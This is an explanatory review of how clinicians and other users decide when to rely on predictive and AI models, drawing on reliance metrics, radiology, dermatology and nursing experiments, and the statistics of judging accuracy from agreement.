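# How clinicians and other users judge where a predictive model is reliable, and how that judgement changes decisions

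## What users need to know about a model's accuracy, and what they can see of it

A predictive model takes data about a case and estimates something nobody yet knows for certain, such as whether a patient is developing sepsis, whether a mole is malignant, or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some models are point scores that a nurse could add up by hand. Others use rules learned from thousands of past records or images, and the newest are language models, which write their advice in sentences. In hospitals, courts and child-welfare offices, a person usually makes the decision, with the model's output as advice. Whether anyone benefits depends on how often the model is right and when the person follows it.

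Users have little evidence for judging where a model is reliable. A physician may know only one accuracy figure, a colleague's opinion and a few cases she remembers. Yet a model can be accurate on sharp scans and inaccurate on blurred ones, or do well in adults and poorly in children. A model's subgroup accuracy is how often it is right for one kind of case, and its error boundary is the division between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Its reputation is what users believe about its accuracy, overall or for one kind of case, whether or not the belief is true.

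### From output to decision

A prediction may reach a clinician as a risk score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis. A risk score might give a 12% chance of death within a month, and the clinician decides whether 12% is high. An alert interrupts the clinician when the score passes a threshold, so someone has already decided what counts as high. An alert system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A suggested diagnosis names a condition, sometimes with a confidence figure or a mark on the image. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, groups the working arrangements into three broad modes. The model may act as an assistant or second reader, sort cases by urgency or pass some to a human, or draft something that a clinician checks and signs.

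*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes a tendency among clinicians to take a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance. Researchers sometimes treat the absence of an alert as a neutral prediction, but this can be wrong because it assumes that users then act as if there were no model.

Accuracy is a fact about the model and the cases it meets. Trust is an attitude, which Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe as a physician's belief in the system's reliability. Reliance is behaviour: how far the user's decision follows the model's output. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give it a formula:

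γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the model's recommendation, and y^H is what the human would have recommended alone. The formula counts only cases where y^AI and y^H differ, because a user who already agrees with the model has no need to switch to its recommendation.

Overreliance means following the model where it is wrong and the user could have done better. Underreliance means rejecting or discounting the model where it is right and the user is wrong. To establish either one, a researcher needs both the right answer and the answer the user would have given without the model. Many studies collect only the right answer.

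Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that this bias causes in clinical work. Clinicians make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

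### One model, four results

Suppose a model is 95% accurate for 80% of patients and 70% accurate for the other 20%, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A clinician working without the model is 80% accurate in both groups. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

| What the clinician does | Strong group (800 patients) | Weak group (200 patients) | All patients |
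|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 640 | 160 | 800 (80%) |
| Always follows it | 760 | 140 | 900 (90%) |
| Follows it only in the strong group | 760 | 160 | 920 (92%) |
| Follows it only in the weak group | 640 | 140 | 780 (78%) |

The model returns the same 1,000 predictions in every row. The clinician in the last row mistakes the groups where the model is unreliable for those where it is reliable, and vice versa. She therefore makes worse decisions than she would have without the model, even though it is more accurate overall than she is. The published accuracy of 90% would have helped her a good deal, since it shows that always following the model is better than never following it. It could not have raised her accuracy to 92%, because it doesn't show how the model's accuracy differs between groups.

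A clinician's accuracy also depends on which patients she follows the model for, not just how many. The clinician who reaches 92% follows it for 80% of patients. A colleague who also followed it for 80% of patients, but chose them without regard to group, would be right for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%. Guo and colleagues separate the losses from these two sources. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from failing to distinguish cases where the model is more likely to be right from cases where the human is.

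The same example shows why judging users by hindsight is risky. Assume that the clinician's errors and the model's are independent within each group. The clinician who reaches 92% accuracy follows the model in the strong group, where it is wrong and she would have been right for 0.05 × 0.80 × 800 = 32 patients. She overrules it in the weak group, where it is right and she is wrong for 0.70 × 0.20 × 200 = 28 patients. Judged by hindsight, these are 32 cases of overreliance and 28 of underreliance, although she followed the best policy open to someone who knows only the groups. To avoid them, she would have to recognise individual errors.

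Guo and colleagues object for a related reason to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The definition does not separate a false belief about how often the model is right from a poor choice in the case at hand. It also leads to contradictions. When a human and a model together do better than the human alone but worse than the model alone, the human seems to have relied on the model too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often attribute most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted, and call it overreliance. Guo and colleagues propose instead comparing the user's γ with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This is the better standard for judging a person, but it requires data that most clinical studies do not have.

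### What a user can go on

In practice, the clinician doesn't get the two columns of the table. Her most official source may be a published accuracy figure, which is typically an average over test patients who may differ from hers. Colleagues can tell her what the average leaves out ("it's useless after surgery"), but each bases that opinion on a few cases, probably the memorable ones, and perhaps on a different mix of patients.

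A clinician can see at once whether a model's prediction matches her own judgement, but a match is weak evidence of accuracy because both may be wrong. Outcome feedback, which is learning afterwards what the right answer was, would be better evidence. However, it often comes late or not at all, and treatment can change the outcome that the model predicted.

Even with complete feedback, a clinician learns slowly about the rarer kinds of case. Of the 50 patients in the example, about ten belong to the group where the model is weak. On average, the model will get three of those ten wrong, and the clinician alone would get two wrong. Her evidence that she should stop following the model for this group is therefore one extra error, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse.

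### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Evidence suggests that surveys of trust are a poor guide to how people use a model. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online pilot with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Before learning whether each recommendation was correct, participants accepted or rejected it and rated how far they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it.

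They rated the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations, though this count includes 26 missing answers that the researchers coded as rejections. Without the missing answers, they rejected 86 of 654.

The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. By the researchers' coding, they were right 66% of the time, whereas they would have been right 48% of the time by accepting every recommendation and 52% by rejecting every one. The lower ratings reflect this, but doubt often did not lead to rejection. Averages cannot show whether the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it anyway. The pilot collected no unaided answers, so it is unclear how many of the 374 count as overreliance in the strict sense. Nurses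 also do not ordinarily make all the diagnoses the task required.

Küper and colleagues found nearly the opposite behaviour in 223 dermatologists. The participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. They were told that the AI was 80% accurate, and the researchers made it wrong on five images. When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They kept an initially correct answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

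The dermatologists relied far too little on the AI, even though the researchers had told them its true overall accuracy. By the paper's counts, they were right in 63.9% of cases before the advice and 64.9% after it, while the AI alone was right in 79%. In 1,953 cases, either the dermatologist or the AI was right and the other was wrong. The AI was right in 71% of these cases, but the dermatologists gave up their first verdict in only 221 of them, about 11%. (The researchers scored answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these first verdicts reflected indecision.)

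Stated trust weakly predicted behaviour here. Küper and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far a user moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between the user's first estimate and the advice. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 when the advice is 80 has given it a weight of 0.2. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in that measure. More trusting dermatologists followed correct advice more often but also gave up more of their own correct answers, so they followed more advice without being more selective.

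Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because one tested specialists reading images and the other tested mostly nurses reading primary-care stories. The procedure may also matter, because the dermatologists, unlike the nurses, committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The dermatologists also had little chance to become selective about the advice. The researchers had scattered the AI's errors at random over the images, so no kind of image was more prone to errors, and they revealed the right answers only at the end.

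### How often support helps

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 published studies of AI support for clinicians and counted positive findings in 121 (about 86%), but they warn against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness. The studies measured different things, including diagnostic accuracy, time saved and user acceptance, often in controlled settings. Few looked at what happened to patients. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four used patients' clinical outcomes. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used self-reports and 17 observed behaviour; some did both.

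In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, including only those with at least 30 clinicians, and described the results as mixed. One of their most consistent findings was that wrong AI advice made clinicians perform worse, as it did in nine of ten studies. Explanations of the model's reasoning, a popular remedy, improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

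The measured benefit of AI depends on what the combination of person and AI is compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends that work to 1,955 results. In the larger set, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 when the human was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

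The colleague in the worked example fits this pattern, since his 88% was better than the clinician's 80% but worse than the model's 90%. These averages cannot show that real users fall short of the model for the same reason he did, and the results varied widely between experiments. Clinical studies show a similar pattern, however. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, drew on 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that clinician and AI together rarely achieve full complementarity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, report that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and call the evidence preliminary.

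Almost none of this research shows how a user's view of a model develops. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two took place in real clinical settings and one followed decisions over time. None examined what happens when clinicians receive feedback on performance.

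## Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, and radiologists who discounted good ones

The nurses often accepted a language model's wrong advice, while the dermatologists rarely accepted an AI's corrections. Two experiments with radiologists show a similar contrast and are detailed enough to look for its causes. Radiologists reading mammograms did far worse when a suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Radiologists reading chest X-rays did not improve on average when they saw a model's predictions, even though the model outperformed most of them.

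### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

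The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The last column applies their two rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the set of 40.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion in that set would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did as well. Accuracy was almost the same across experience levels when the suggestion was right, but differed by 26 percentage points when it was wrong. All three groups still misjudged about one mammogram in five when the suggested category was right, so they rejected some good suggestions too.

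It is harder to say how much of this was overreliance. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows which mammograms the radiologists would have got wrong alone. If right suggestions did no harm, the radiologists' unaided accuracy was at most about 80%, and wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by at most 60 points. The true drop could be much smaller. Each radiologist also saw each mammogram only once, so the right and wrong suggestions were for different images. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder, that would explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the gap is so large.

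The ten correct suggestions at the start, which HealthDay (2023) calls a training set, gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it began to fail. But they were misleading evidence, because a system with the 70% accuracy of the later set would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). Someone who started with no idea of the accuracy, and who could tell that all ten were right, might reasonably have estimated it at 11/12, or 92%, and following such a system closely is sensible until its errors show.

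All 27 radiologists went through this opening run, so the study cannot isolate its effect. That would have required a second group that saw the same 12 errors without the run, or with some errors mixed into the first ten. The accuracy figures also pool all 12 errors, so they cannot show whether the radiologists became warier as the errors mounted.

### Chest X-rays with real predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as a working paper in 2023) tested a real model with a much larger group of 227 professional radiologists, who read X-rays of 324 past patients. The model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

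They read the X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three together. The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
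- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for judging all these readings. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the model's but no closer to the experts' verdicts, which were coded as 0 or 1. Without the AI's predictions or the clinical history, a radiologist's estimate differed from the verdict by 0.226 on average. Seeing the AI's predictions changed that difference by +0.003 (standard error 0.004). Seeing the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%.

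By the experts' standard, the model ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. But when the researchers scored everyone against the other participants' readings, the model beat 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those readings had included the clinical history. The AI's average effect varied less with the choice of standard, ranging from a gain of 0.006 to a loss of 0.019 across the alternatives. The evidence that the AI gave no average benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that most of these radiologists should have deferred to the model.

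The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists' answers improved when the model gave a probability close to zero, but got worse when it gave a middling one, which also led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. The model also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, but worsened the answers of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Few cases had a predicted probability above 80%, so the effect of high predictions remains unclear.

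### The weight of the AI's evidence

More information should not make a person's decisions worse on average, provided that she uses it correctly. The losses at middling probabilities therefore point to a mistake in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. To find it, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian, an ideal reader who gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight that past cases justify. They used this equation:

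log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist gives weight b to the AI factor and weight d to her own reading, and a Bayesian would set both to 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger, which is a narrower sense of "automation bias" than the usual one.

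The estimate uses only the second and third designs, because it needs the same radiologist to read the same patient's X-ray with and without the AI. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the experts' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones, which gave them an estimate of what a Bayesian would conclude from both. The AI's information overlaps with the radiologist's because both read the same X-ray, so the researchers fitted three versions of the equation that differ in whether the radiologist allows for this overlap. In the version that fitted best, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as unrelated to their own reading, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

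In an invented example, 15% of patients have a lung opacity (odds of 0.176). A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 25% (odds of 0.333). The AI puts it at 40% (odds of 0.667), and 40% of X-rays with that prediction do show an opacity. The prediction by itself raises the odds from 0.176 to 0.667, so the AI factor is 3.78.

The radiologist has already seen the shadow that led the AI to its figure, so the two readings are not independent evidence. If they were, her odds should rise to 0.333 × 3.78 = 1.26, a probability of 56%. But suppose that 30% of past X-rays that she rated at 25% and the AI rated at 40% had an opacity. The right answer is then 30%, and the AI's prediction should multiply her odds by only 1.29.

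With the estimated weights, her final odds are 3.78^0.26 × 0.333^0.88 = 1.41 × 0.38 = 0.54, or a probability of 35%. She gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if its evidence were separate from hers, but because it was not, she still overshot the Bayesian answer of 30%. The difference can change the patient's care. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, so follow-up is worthwhile when the probability is above one third. She would not have recommended follow-up at 25%, and a Bayesian would not at 30%, but at 35% she does.

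The radiologist relied on the AI too much as judged by the weight of advice, the measure used with the dermatologists, even though she underweighted it according to the Bayesian equation. She moved 10 of the 15 points towards the AI's figure, a weight of about 0.66, whereas a Bayesian would have moved five, a weight of 0.33. The results differ because b describes how she treated the evidence she thought the AI was giving, and she was wrong about how much of it was new.

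Underweighting alone could not have caused the losses. If a radiologist judges the new evidence correctly but gives it too little weight, her estimate moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If that shift changes her decision, a Bayesian would have changed it too. Ignoring the overlap can move her estimate too far, or even in the wrong direction. If only 20% of those past X-rays had shown an opacity, the radiologist in the example should have lowered her estimate.

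Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real readings by how a reader who ignored the overlap would have moved. In 25% of them, she would have moved in the right direction and not too far, and the AI cut these readings' average distance from the verdict by 0.095. In 52%, she would have moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and the AI increased the distance by 0.032. In the remaining 22% or so, she would have moved in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the distance by 0.042. Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to an increase of about 0.002, close to the average effect of zero in the whole experiment.

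The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and those were the cases where it helped. This does not fit another explanation the researchers also considered, that fear of liability made radiologists raise their probabilities but never lower them.

The estimate of 0.26, which suggests that radiologists discount good AI, is less secure than the finding that they ignore the overlap and so count the same evidence twice. The estimate takes the radiologists' reported probabilities at face value, but people use probability scales differently. When the researchers first converted each reported probability into the share of such cases in which the condition was present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists then hardly favoured their own readings, although the version in which they ignore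 the overlap still fitted best.

Either mistake affects how a hospital should divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign readings for airspace opacity, given how the radiologists behaved. Even when a missed finding was assumed to be very harmful, the best assignment used radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have given many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI. The best assignment therefore depends on radiologists' present habits, which training might change.

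### Why the two experiments differ

The two results are partly compatible. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI's evidence across all cases. The same radiologist could follow some wrong suggestions and still give the AI too little weight overall. The mammogram readers rejected some right suggestions, and the chest X-ray readers moved towards uncertain predictions that made their answers worse. But the experiments differed in several ways that could affect how much radiologists relied on the AI.

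A radiologist can adopt a BI-RADS category without further thought, but she has to decide what to do with a probability of 40%. A probability also shows her when a prediction is uncertain, whereas the planted wrong categories looked as definite as the right ones. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The chest X-ray results give some reason for caution, since the openly uncertain predictions were the ones that did the harm. A direct test would show the same model's output to some radiologists as categories and to others as probabilities.

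**Simulated and real errors.** Researchers who plant errors can put them anywhere, including on images that no working model would misread, so knowing where real models fail doesn't help a radiologist spot them. Real errors can also mislead the people reading the images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers used the tool.

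This comes closer to measuring overreliance than the mammogram experiment with planted errors, because the same readers had judged the same images unaided. The errors were omissions, and the lack of a mark plainly influenced the readers. False marks did not lead to more false alarms. On 14 healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly passed as healthy, rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark carried a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram with marks scored at 35% and 10%, the number of readers who wrongly marked an area for recall fell from six to two.

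Another possible explanation is that the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. Their results on the cancers the tool found would help settle this, since a general reluctance to recall should have lowered sensitivity for those cancers too.

**How often the AI was wrong.** In the pilot, 28 of the 60 AI outputs were wrong. Researchers choose such sets because rare errors are hard to study, but the error rate determines whether the same behaviour helps or harms. Take an inexperienced reader from the first experiment, who was right 79.7% of the time after a right suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. If she would have been right 70% of the time alone, she gains from the system as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases. At the experiment's 30%, she loses. (The calculation assumes that she would follow it just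 as readily at either rate.)

AI support has shown a benefit in real screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial compared two ways of organising the work, so it cannot show how often individual radiologists followed wrong advice. It does show that the kind of losses seen in reader studies need not outweigh the gains in practice.

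The first ten suggestions the mammogram readers saw were all correct. Before the chest X-ray readers started, they saw charts of the model's accuracy and its predictions on 50 randomly chosen X-rays, and had to pass a comprehension test. The random examples were a fairer sample of how the model behaved. This may have kept the radiologists from trusting it too much, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other differences between the studies. Still, at the end, only 16% of the chest X-ray readers thought the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

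Radiologists who see the AI's answer before forming their own may anchor on it, while those who answer first may defend what they said. The chest X-ray experiment gives some direct evidence, because readers in its third design always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI moved them about as far as it moved readers in the first design, who saw its prediction together with the image (the difference was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.009). Order alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation, at least for probabilities, though readers in the third design also read every X-ray a second time.

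Earlier computer-aided detection programs for mammography also marked suspicious areas on the image. Several studies found that introducing them could impair radiologists' performance, according to Imaging Technology News (2023).

### Who benefits

Experience seems to protect against wrong advice. The mammogram results suggest this, as does *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly reported an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when they saw its false finding. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The readings without AI make the shift easier to attribute to the AI, but the study had only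 nine readers and 30 such readings per group.

Agarwal and colleagues report, however, that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist benefited from AI. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Experienced radiologists may lose less from wrong advice but also gain less from right advice, since they would often have found the answer themselves. Whether they benefit more than beginners then depends on how often the AI is wrong, and on which cases.

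Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for a better predictor in the same data. He measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy and calibration, which is how closely average confidence matches average accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated. He calculated both measures without the patient whose result he was predicting, so that one unlucky reading wouldn't make a radiologist look both weak at first and much improved later.

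Radiologists' average accuracy over 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Their accuracy alone was weakly linked to the gain (p = 0.052). When Martin considered accuracy and calibration together, less accurate radiologists gained more, by 0.69 percentage points for each standard deviation. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, better calibrated ones gained more, by 0.49 points.

A plausible reason is that a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better tell when to defer to the AI. The evidence that calibration matters is thin, though. The result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054), and it was clearly weaker with a stricter measure that checks calibration at each level of confidence (p = 0.24). The result is also only an association, so it does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their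 own accuracy would help them use AI.

Reliance also changes over time, which short experiments cannot show. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of these reports, while others accepted nearly all of them.

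The radiologists may have learned that the AI's reports were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Agreement rates cannot distinguish the two, because they do not include an independent check of who was right. Later scans offer a partial check on the opposite kind of disagreement, where a radiologist diagnosed a clot and the AI did not. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared a real clot by then. Patient mortality did not change over the rollout.

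## Judging a model without being shown the right answers

Agreement rates alone could not show whether the radiologists were right to accept more of the AI's findings, and a user who never sees the right answers has the same problem when she judges a model from her own experience. Sometimes the decision prevents her from learning the outcome, as when a college rejects an applicant and never finds out how she would have done. The user can still notice how often the model agrees with her and whether it makes mistakes on cases that look easy. The experiments on these two cues used lay people and simple tasks, but the arithmetic behind the cues also applies to clinicians.

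### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked online workers to predict whether one person at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each couple, participants read 22 facts, such as the couple's ages and how attractive one had found the other, and made a prediction. They then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and gave a final answer. A pilot study had already shown which couples people felt confident about and what most people predicted.

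In the first experiment, 301 participants began with 20 couples of the kind people feel confident about. Everyone saw the same couples, but the researchers varied the model's predictions so that they matched the usual human answer for 40%, 70% or 100% of the couples. All three versions of the model were right on 14 of the 20. The participants, who were never shown any of the right answers, then judged ten couples of the kind people feel unsure about, for which all three versions made the same predictions.

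For these ten couples, participants who had seen more agreement switched to the model's answer more often when it differed from their first answer. This switching rate, the γ in Guo and colleagues' formula, was about half a standard deviation higher in the 100% group than in the 40% group. The increase appeared both where the model was right and where it was wrong. Participants who had seen more agreement also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable.

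The extra trust was not justified by accuracy, because both versions made six errors on the first 20 couples. Most people were confidently wrong about six of these couples. The version that always matched the usual answer was wrong about the same six, so it could not have corrected any of those mistakes. The version that matched the usual answer for 40% of couples was right about all six and wrong about six others. Participants therefore relied most on the version that was least able to correct their mistakes.

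For the second experiment, Lu and Yin recruited 466 new participants and told them, after the first 20 couples, how accurate the model had been. They set its accuracy and its agreement with the usual answer each at 50% or 80%. This time, participants' reliance on the model depended on the accuracy figure, and agreement had no clear effect. People who heard that the model was 80% accurate followed it a little more when it had often disagreed with them, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.166).

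Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves, which would be reasonable. If a model agrees with a participant about ten of 20 couples and is wrong about four, she can have been right about at most 14 (70%), the ten on which they agreed and the four the model got wrong. If it had agreed with her about 16 and still been wrong about four, she might have been right about all 20.

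Showing people a model's overall accuracy can correct their preference for models that agree with them. But Lu and Yin warn that people may put too much weight on an accuracy figure based on only a few cases. A model that gets 16 of 20 cases right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy of 65% or 90%.

### How much agreement can reveal

Take a yes-or-no question, a model with accuracy p and a user with accuracy q, and suppose that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q):

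agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table applies this to a good model and a poor one. The last column gives roughly the minimum number of cases needed to tell them apart, which is the number at which the gap between their agreement rates equals two standard errors of an observed rate.

| User's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 60% accurate model | Gap | Cases needed |
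|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% | 27 points | 11 |
| 80% | 74% | 56% | 18 points | 28 |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 6 points | 275 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none | no number is enough |

A clinician who gets 95% of routine cases right could tell the two models apart after about a dozen such cases. On difficult cases, where she is right 60% of the time, she would need hundreds. Her agreement with a model is therefore least informative where she most needs help. If she judged the model on routine cases and assumed that it did as well on difficult ones, nothing in her experience would support that assumption. Lu and Yin's participants did something similar when they applied their impression of the model from confident cases to uncertain ones.

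Overconfidence makes a user's estimate of a model's accuracy worse. A user who thinks she is always right will take the rate at which the model agrees with her to be its accuracy. If she is in fact right 60% of the time, she will estimate that a 90% accurate model is only 58% accurate. Lu and Yin expect overconfident people to underestimate models in this way and then rely on them too little.

A user who knew her own accuracy could correct for it by rearranging the formula:

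p = (agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

With 58% agreement and q = 0.6, this gives the model's correct accuracy, 90%. But if she believes she is right 70% of the time, it gives 70%, so overestimating her own accuracy by ten points makes her underestimate the model's by 20. Lu and Yin recommend letting people make unaided decisions on past cases and then showing them how they did. That would give the user a better value for q, though not for p.

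Agreement between a user and a model is better evidence that the model is accurate when a question has many possible answers, because if both are wrong, they are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. A user who is right 60% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate model in 54% of cases and with a 60% accurate model in 38%. That gap is 17 points, compared with six if there were only two possible diagnoses. Real errors tend to cluster on a few plausible diagnoses, so the true gap would be smaller.

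**Shared errors.** The table is calculated as if the user's errors and the model's were independent, but both may misread the same blurred image, and a model trained on clinicians' past diagnoses can reproduce their mistakes. If the probability that both are right exceeds pq by c, the probability that both are wrong also rises by c, so the probability that they agree rises by 2c.

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the usual human answer and the model were each right about 70% of the couples, so independent errors would have produced 58% agreement. The researchers produced agreement of 40%, 70% and 100% by changing only how far the errors overlapped.

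A model that shares a user's mistakes can look better to her than a more accurate one. For example, a user who is right 60% of the time might have to choose between two models. One is also 60% accurate and makes exactly the same mistakes she does, so it always agrees with her. The other is 90% accurate with independent errors, and agrees with her 58% of the time. If she chooses by agreement, she will take the first model and stay at 60%.

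### Agreement on uncertain cases

A sensible user would give a model's agreement less weight when unsure of their own answer. Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 participants, tested whether people do this. In every group, the model was right about ten of 12 couples and matched the usual human answer for eight. The groups differed in whether people felt confident about the couples where the model matched that answer, and about those where it didn't. As in the first experiment, nobody learned how accurate the model was.

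Lu and Yin predicted that people would rely on a model more if it agreed with their confident judgements and less if it disagreed with them, but neither prediction held for all groups. Disagreement on confident cases lowered reliance among people whose agreements with the model had also been on confident cases, but made no detectable difference among those who had agreed with it mostly when unsure. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may pay too little attention when a model contradicts one of the few things they are sure of.

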